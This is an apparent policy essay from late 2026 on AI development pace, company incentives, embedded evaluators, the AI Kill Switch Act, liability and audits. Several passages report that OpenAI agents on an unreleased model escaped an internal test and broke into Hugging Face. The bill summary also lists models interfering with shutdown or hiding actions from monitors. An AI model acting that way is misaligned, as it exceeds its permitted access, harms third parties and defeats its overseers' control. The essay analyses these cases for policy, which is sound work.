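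Anthropic and OpenAI together dominate the frontier, and they say their lead is growing. If their unreleased models are frightening enough to justify slowing down, they can slow down, and they would benefit from it. A damaging cyberattack by one of their products could lead to enormous compensation claims, and customers prefer reliable models. So they don't need an exemption from competition law or a government approval system. If they refuse to slow down until they get the rules they want, their warnings were probably an attempt to shape the rules to suit themselves, which is known as regulatory capture.

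The companies reply that they can't see whether others are being equally careful, that an agreement to slow down might break competition law, and that a company that is cautious alone falls behind its rivals.

Sacks is right that they need no permission to slow down alone, as their own pauses have shown. He is also partly right about the cost. Anthropic's shares had slipped below their $83 offer price the week before Amodei's November essay, according to Parekh (2026), and rose after he announced the delay. But investors may have been responding to his statement in the same essay that Anthropic was using Claude to replace software it had bought from other companies. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell.

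His claim that the two companies are the frontier has held up less well. It may be true of their share of revenue, but other companies' models are close to theirs. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October and says the latest ranks first on an index of coding agents. Microsoft's published score puts its base model close to the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped, at least one other company could probably take the lead within months.

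Sacks is also inconsistent about competition law. He told the companies that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it", but he also told them to stop asking for an exemption that would let them "form a cartel". American law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and an agreement not to build more capable models might break that rule. The companies can't use the law as an excuse for everything, though. Amodei claims only that "some forms" of coordination are legally difficult, and each company can publish its safety rules or announce its own limits without making an agreement with a rival.

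His reliance on liability has a weakness too. A company can pay for damage only up to what it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter it from risking a disaster that would bankrupt it or leave nobody to sue. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and in November he opposed letting companies use compliance with regulation as a defence against lawsuits. On this point his proposal was stricter than the one Sacks had accused him of wanting.

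### How much time would a slowdown buy?

In September, Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Two companies can't gain that much time by themselves if others keep going. In his November essay, he wrote that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that their lead over Chinese companies is rarely more than six to 12 months. Suppose the third-placed American company is three months behind. If OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped for six months, the frontier would stand still for about three months, until the third company caught up and began to advance it.

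If every American developer joined in, they could gain six to 12 months before Chinese companies caught up. That would be useful, but it is less than one to two years, and it would use up the American lead. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing could provide the time without giving up that lead. That would require China to slow down as well, either by agreement or because export controls hold it back. He wants to keep the controls, but the more they restrict Chinese developers, the less reason Beijing has to accept an agreement that keeps it behind.

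These estimates assume that rivals keep their present pace, but rivals that copy the leaders would probably slow down too. Even if they didn't, a few months could be valuable to safety researchers who knew how they wanted to use the time. Sacks's advice is therefore good for a short delay but not enough for a long one.

### Which steps need a government

Companies can do more alone than their calls for legislation might suggest.

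| Step | Can one company do it? | What would need rivals or a government | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay its own training | Yes | Nothing | Anthropic and OpenAI have both done it |
| Admit embedded evaluators | Yes | Making the access permanent and covering unwilling rivals | Begun, with less access than promised |
| Publish capability scores | Yes | A common test and unit | OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have published perplexity scores |
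| Wait before using a new model to build the next | Yes | Binding rivals | Anthropic is trying 14 days |
| Agree a common capability limit | No | Rivals' consent and possibly legal clearance | Nobody has named a limit |
| Stop a developer that refuses | No | Legal authority | No general law; one export order in June |
| Slow Chinese developers | No | An agreement or export controls | Talks on incidents; chip controls |

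The first four steps are within each company's power, and several have begun. Anthropic could also extend its 14-day wait to the 60 days it wants Congress to require. By the arithmetic above, it would lose about four more days of progress if its next model speeds up research by a tenth, and 23 more if the model doubles the speed. The larger loss would give Anthropic a stronger reason to want its competitors bound by the same rule.

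The last three steps need other companies or governments, but they could also gain a year or more. Asking for a law isn't evidence of bad faith if the law would do something the company can't do itself. It becomes suspicious when the company uses the absence of a law as an excuse for not taking a step it could manage on its own.

### Who watches the evaluators?

Embedded evaluators are meant to answer the complaint that companies can't see what their rivals are doing. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Karpf replies that banks put up with supervisors because the law requires it and regulators can impose heavy fines. He thinks voluntary evaluators would be closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001.

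Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he writes that its competitors offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure salaries. Evaluators who earn similar salaries from Anthropic investors are hardly independent, and he expects those who earn a fifth as much to end up applying for jobs at Anthropic. Sacks, who wants much less regulation than Karpf does, also doubts that METR is independent and says it has ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

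METR's record at Anthropic is better than this suggests, since it took no payment for its October assessment and had publicly questioned the company's risk report. But Anthropic removed much of the evidence before the public saw it. thezvi writes that at both OpenAI and Anthropic, the commitment to employee-like access has "not entirely survived contact with reality" because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Competitors learn little from an inspection if the inspected company can decide what the inspector may publish.

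A law could fix some of this by guaranteeing evaluators access and letting them report to a regulator under confidentiality rules. Funding evaluators through a levy on all the companies would make them less dependent on any one company. A law would not solve the problem of expertise, since a regulator would recruit from the same small group of people.

### Should the companies decide at all?

Karpf's larger objection is that Amodei is the wrong person to design the rules. He thinks that all three steps in the September plan would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He would rather the Federal Trade Commission use its existing powers more aggressively.

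The November proposals address part of this. They would let officials block Anthropic's training, leave states free to go further and keep the company liable for harm. But a company's lobbying matters more than its chief executive's essays. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. He called the new essay "very good" but predicted that Anthropic would still oppose strong legislation.

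Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects from the other side. He argues that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but not about how to ensure that the officials who could switch it off are trustworthy, and that incumbents with large legal teams would write the rules. Exempting smaller developers protects them at first, but a challenger would face the full cost of complying just as it caught up. These concerns are a good reason for clear legal standards and a right of appeal, but a weaker reason for leaving the same power with executives, whom the public can't vote out either.

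### Is Anthropic itself racing?

Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts careful practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He tells recruits who joined because of a particular practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become more interested in it. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

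thezvi thinks this concession gives the game away. In his view Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also run the race to the top, and other companies join both races. If the safety standards at the top are still too low, that is a poor bargain. Amodei also admits in a footnote that the strategy works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, so it can't by itself justify trying to stay there.

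Anthropic told investors before its share sale that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". It later delayed its next model by six weeks, which is evidence against the harshest reading of the filing, but a company can do that and still be racing. So far, Anthropic has not slowed down enough to clearly give up its lead.

In January Amodei had said he would prefer a pause if every competitor joined it. By November he opposed a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on rivals. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, and why he is confident that Anthropic would recognise when it ought to stop.

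### Those who want a full stop

Senator Bernie Sanders compares the situation to driving towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator is not enough. He and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until federal rules are in place.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, give a more technical argument for going further than Amodei. They say neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell what a model might do in future, so approving models one at a time would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". If they are right, Amodei's second and fifth principles would fail for the same reason as his promise to stop if AI proved unsafe, since all three depend on someone recognising the danger in time.

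A permanent ban raises a similar problem, because somebody has to decide when a model has become superintelligent. Legislators could avoid that decision by limiting computing power to well below the level thought dangerous, but as methods improved, developers could build increasingly capable models within the limit. A ban would also give up some of the medical and scientific benefits that Amodei wants. People who think extinction is a serious possibility will accept that loss more readily than those who think the main danger is a series of expensive cyberattacks.

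### Judging people with something to gain

Nearly everyone in the dispute has an interest in the outcome. Anthropic and OpenAI could benefit from rules that make it harder to catch up with them. A perplexity limit would use a measure that OpenAI chose and already tracks. Sacks, who told CBS News that concern about AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026), is a technology investor. Trump has promised economic growth from AI. These interests are a reason to check their claims more carefully, but they don't determine whether the claims are true.

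A columnist in the Hindustan Times wondered whether the executives wanted a slowdown as an excuse for stalled progress. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before makes that unlikely, as do OpenAI's falling perplexity scores.

Coxon reportedly left shares behind, so his warning is hard to explain as a sales pitch, though he could still be wrong about the danger. OpenAI showed its competitors where its pretraining stood, and Anthropic gave up at least six weeks. These sacrifices make it more likely that the two companies mean some of what they say, although both sacrifices were small compared with the amounts the companies were raising from investors.

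Bullock has suggested an easier way to test Anthropic's sincerity, by writing the strong federal bill that Amodei's essay describes and seeing whether the company supports it. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, the month Amodei has to decide whether to begin training the next model.

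## What each explanation implies for blame and for policy

The Congress that takes office in January 2027 will have to consider AI bills based on different ideas of what is going wrong. People who think nobody can stop AI development mostly want ways to shut down dangerous systems and limit the damage. Those who think companies choose the pace want to make them pay for harm or ask for permission. Those who blame rivalry want rules that bind every developer and someone to check that developers follow them.

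Who deserves blame depends on which explanation is right. If AI development proceeds whatever anyone decides, it makes little sense to blame a company for the pace, but the company can still be at fault for running a dangerous system it has no way to switch off. If the pace is a strategy, executives and investors are to blame for it too. If competition drives the pace, legislators who could have changed the rules share the blame, and a company deserves more of it if it refused precautions it could have afforded.

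### Powers to shut a system down

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is a remedy that makes sense even if more capable AI is coming regardless. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. It applies to companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from doing so in the previous year.

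These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. They would also have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. Such incidents include a model interfering with an order to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Unintended conduct that kills ten people or does $100 million of damage also counts.

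The secretary of homeland security could then order the company to respond in proportion to the danger. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that an order might begin by reducing a model's computing power or disabling one capability, and that the company would carry it out because officials would have no direct means of doing so. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and later go to a federal appeals court, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime.

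The bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and most of the attacking agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped. Congress could easily make this explicit. A company also has to know what to shut down, which OpenAI did not know for nine days.

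A company that defied an emergency order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. Anthropic's revenue in October was running at about $220 million a day, so the fine alone might not deter it. The department could also ask the attorney general to take the company to court, which would probably worry its executives more.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects companies to do only what the law requires. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he calls this "a sort of false baseline of safety". But OpenAI ran its hacking tests without the monitoring it already used elsewhere, so even a modest legal minimum might have improved on what it did voluntarily.

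The danger of political abuse is a better objection. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* warns that officials could shut down models whose output they dislike. It calls for a clear threshold for action and a judge's review of each shutdown. It cites the example of an Anthropic draft that defines catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Precise numbers protect companies from arbitrary orders, but the Kill Switch Act's vaguer triggers, such as concealment, would let officials act before anyone is hurt. Officials already took two models offline in June without publishing their reasons, so a law that listed the permitted grounds and required a report to Congress might restrain them as well as empower them.

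The bill is about control of systems and would not let officials stop a company from training a more capable model. A gloomy forecast is not necessarily a reason to give up on doing more, though someone who holds the momentum view might think the bill is the most that anyone can achieve. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* argues that people will probably either hand control to AI or have it taken from them, because competitors that keep humans in charge would lose out. But the first of the four possible endings it gives for the race is that an agreement or an outside force stops it. Its forecast is about the present course, which people could still change.

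### Making developers pay for harm

On the strategy view, companies go fast because they expect to gain more than they lose, so one remedy is to make them pay for more of the damage they cause. Suppose a company could spend $10 million on a precaution that removes a 1% chance of $2 billion of damage. The expected damage is $20 million, so the precaution would be worth buying if the company had to pay for all the damage. If victims could recover only a quarter of their losses, the precaution would save the company an expected $5 million, which is less than it costs, so the company would have a financial reason to skip it.

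The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) makes it easier for people to recover such losses. It replaces product liability rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that liability is strict, so victims must prove that a product was defective and caused their damage, but not that anyone was careless. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) says that software now counts as a product even when customers use it over the internet, and that AI providers count as manufacturers.

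Victims would struggle to prove a defect in a model that only its developer can examine. Courts can therefore order a company to disclose evidence, and they will presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. According to Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive*, courts will also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. Stricter safety rules could therefore make it easier to win compensation. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that a product stays under the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it. Companies therefore can't treat a model as finished when they release it.

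The directive would have done little about the Hugging Face attack. Only individuals can claim under it, so Hugging Face would have had to rely on other law. OpenAI also never put its experimental model on the market. In many cases, manufacturers can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could be important for AI because developers don't fully understand what their models learn.

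The rules also depend on national laws, and several governments are late. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that only Hungary had adopted its law by June 2026, and that Ireland had not even published a draft by 4 December. According to Micallef Grimaud's *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026), a separate directive on AI liability would have filled some of the gaps, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

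National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes a draft American bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person. Breaking into another company's servers seems to qualify. This rule would suit autonomous agents better than liability for defective models, because a court could establish what an agent did more easily than whether its model was defective.

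David Sacks prefers liability to a system of government approval, and Constantin presents the European directive as the choice he wants. But the European Union has also kept its AI Act, which regulates AI systems before they do harm. Liability is a weak deterrent to disasters that would bankrupt a company, so there is a good case for having both liability and regulation.

The strategy view also supports giving voters more say over what companies build. Abdul El-Sayed, whom Michigan elected to the Senate in November, campaigned for an agency that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order a pause, according to Freedom Bunker (2026). Freedom Bunker also reports that Sacks, on a podcast after the election, predicted that Democrats would require federal approval of frontier models and that the result would be "a surveillance and censorship state". Some voters have acted more directly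 by passing more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Many were probably concerned about electricity bills, but companies also need data centres to train larger models.

Governments could also break up the largest AI companies or buy shares in them. Breaking them up would reduce each company's power over the public. But in most of the formal models of races, more competitors means less caution, so a breakup could backfire if the competition view is right. Owning shares might give a government votes on how fast a company develops AI, but the government might also profit from faster development.

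### Common rules and outside audits

If rivalry is the problem, each developer needs to know that the others face the same limits. The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July, would use audits to provide that assurance. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a new Commerce Department official would license independent organisations to assess AI companies and how they respond to the risks they find. A company's duties would depend on its revenue and resources. If a company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict its AI development, and the company could face civil or criminal penalties if it refused to comply.

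The bill would therefore help whether AI companies are in an assurance game, where trustworthy audits may be enough, or a prisoner's dilemma, where they also need the penalties. It goes further than the Kill Switch Act because its power to suspend AI development could give the government some control over the pace in an emergency.

But if audit rules let every company train its next model as fast as it likes, all of them can pass and the race will continue. American auditors can't inspect Chinese laboratories without Beijing's consent. Auditing may also get harder. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, says in Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that it is becoming more difficult to understand why models do what they do. An auditor who can't tell whether a model is safe might still sign a report that reassures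 the public.

Illinois legislators have also chosen audits, in SB 315. State laws like this are central to the argument over the FRONTIER Act because its July version would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on audits, transparency and incident reporting. Trahan's November rewrite would let states keep stricter rules. It would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. A single national standard would be simpler for companies, but it might weaken the rules they face if it overrode stricter state laws.

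### What can pass after the election

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need eleven Republican senators to override him, as well as a two-thirds majority in the House.

Before the election, senators were drafting a bipartisan bill that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but also overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Ted Cruz, the Republican negotiator, said in November that he hoped the two parties would agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes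 select committee on AI*).

In late November the Kill Switch Act was still in committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it, though he will be better placed to do so because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post. If these bills fail, particular committee leaders, senators or the president will have blocked them, so blaming technology's momentum would be misleading.

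### Which remedies work under every explanation?

| Remedy | If the momentum view is right | If the strategy view is right | If the competition view is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut systems down | Limits the damage | Makes it harder to claim that nobody could have intervened | Spreads the burden if every developer needs it |
| Prompt incident reports | Help others prepare | Show who ignored a warning | Show which rivals are careless |
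| Outside audits | Find some faults before they do harm | Expose bad decisions | Give careful companies a reason to trust the others |
| Liability | Compensates victims | Makes recklessness more expensive | Works best if all rivals face it |
| A long pause by one company | Achieves little | Slows development, if that company sets the pace | Mostly helps its rivals |

Shutdown powers, incident reports and audits are worth having under all three explanations. Incident reports are probably the best place to start, since they would be a small burden on companies compared with a delay. Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours. That deadline is much more useful than the 15 days in the Kill Switch Act, because the Hugging Face attack was over in about two days.

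It also matters who can read the reports. The Kill Switch Act would exempt companies' non-public information from freedom of information laws. This exemption would protect trade secrets and keep useful details from hackers, but rivals would learn little about one another's safety, and the public would have trouble judging whether officials had acted well. Publishing a summary of each incident without the technical details might be a reasonable compromise.

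None of these three remedies would necessarily slow AI development much, so they are not enough for people who think the main danger is building more capable models at all. The Associated Press reports that one such group, Irreplaceable, has begun a campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier AI development.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, defended a different approach in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They use "normal" to mean that people can keep control of AI without any breakthrough in controlling superintelligent machines. They still consider AI important, comparing it to electricity and the internet, and they explicitly reject technological determinism.

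Narayanan and Kapoor separate progress in AI models from the products companies build with them and from people's adoption of those products. They expect adoption to take decades, because organisations have to change how they work and are rightly slow to trust new tools when mistakes are dangerous. This gives institutions time to adapt. The people who deploy an AI system can limit what it can access, monitor it and install fail-safes that stop it when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments build resilience, meaning the ability to withstand failures and recover, rather than try to confine powerful AI to a few trusted companies.

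The behavior of AI agents in 2026 weakens this account. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any customer had adopted the experimental model. Slow adoption can't protect the public from a system that does harm before its release. AI companies also adopt their own models much faster than hospitals or banks do, and Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. If AI speeds up its own development inside a few companies, other institutions may have less time to adapt than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

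Their practical advice has held up better than their timetable. The July attack succeeded partly because OpenAI had neglected the kind of precautions they recommended. If agents escaped from a company that had used these precautions carefully, that would be much stronger evidence against the advice. This could happen as agents get better at finding software flaws, which is a reason to test the precautions against each new model.

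### How people respond to the explanations

Critics of the 2023 pause letter said that talk of future catastrophe distracts from the harm AI already does. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in a 2025 paper, "Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms". They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits.

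In a survey, people who had just read a few headlines about AI catastrophe worried more about catastrophe, but no less about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were still more concerned about the immediate harms. This is good evidence that a person can worry about both. But the survey can't show whether one subject displaces the other in legislatures and newspapers, where time and space are limited. It also didn't test the narrower complaint that stories about catastrophe make people forget who builds AI.

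An earlier experiment comes closer to that complaint. Ziv Epstein, Sydney Levine, David Rand and Iyad Rahwan published "Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?" in 2020, after a portrait that artists had made with AI sold for $432,500 at Christie's. They gave people a story about a similar artwork and described the AI as a tool or as something more like an agent with a mind of its own. People who read the agent version gave less responsibility to the artist and more to the technologist who developed the AI.

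So describing AI as an agent can shift responsibility from one person to another without removing it from people. If the same is true of accidents, a company that uses somebody else's AI agent may benefit more from this language than the company that built the agent. But people may judge a cyberattack differently from a painting, and the experiment took place before most people had used anything like today's agents.

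There is less direct evidence on fatalism. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that more than half of American adults felt they had little or no control over how AI was used in their lives, and more than half wanted more control. Feeling powerless is different from believing that nobody can do anything, and recent polls suggest that many Americans still expect something of their government. In September 2026, 64% of respondents in an AP-NORC poll said AI was developing "too fast", and in October 66% of registered voters in another survey wanted more regulation. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, although some may have cared only about the data centres.

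None of these polls asked whether people thought a slowdown was possible. That question is worth putting to executives and officials as well as the public, because in an assurance game, companies that expect their rivals to race will race too.
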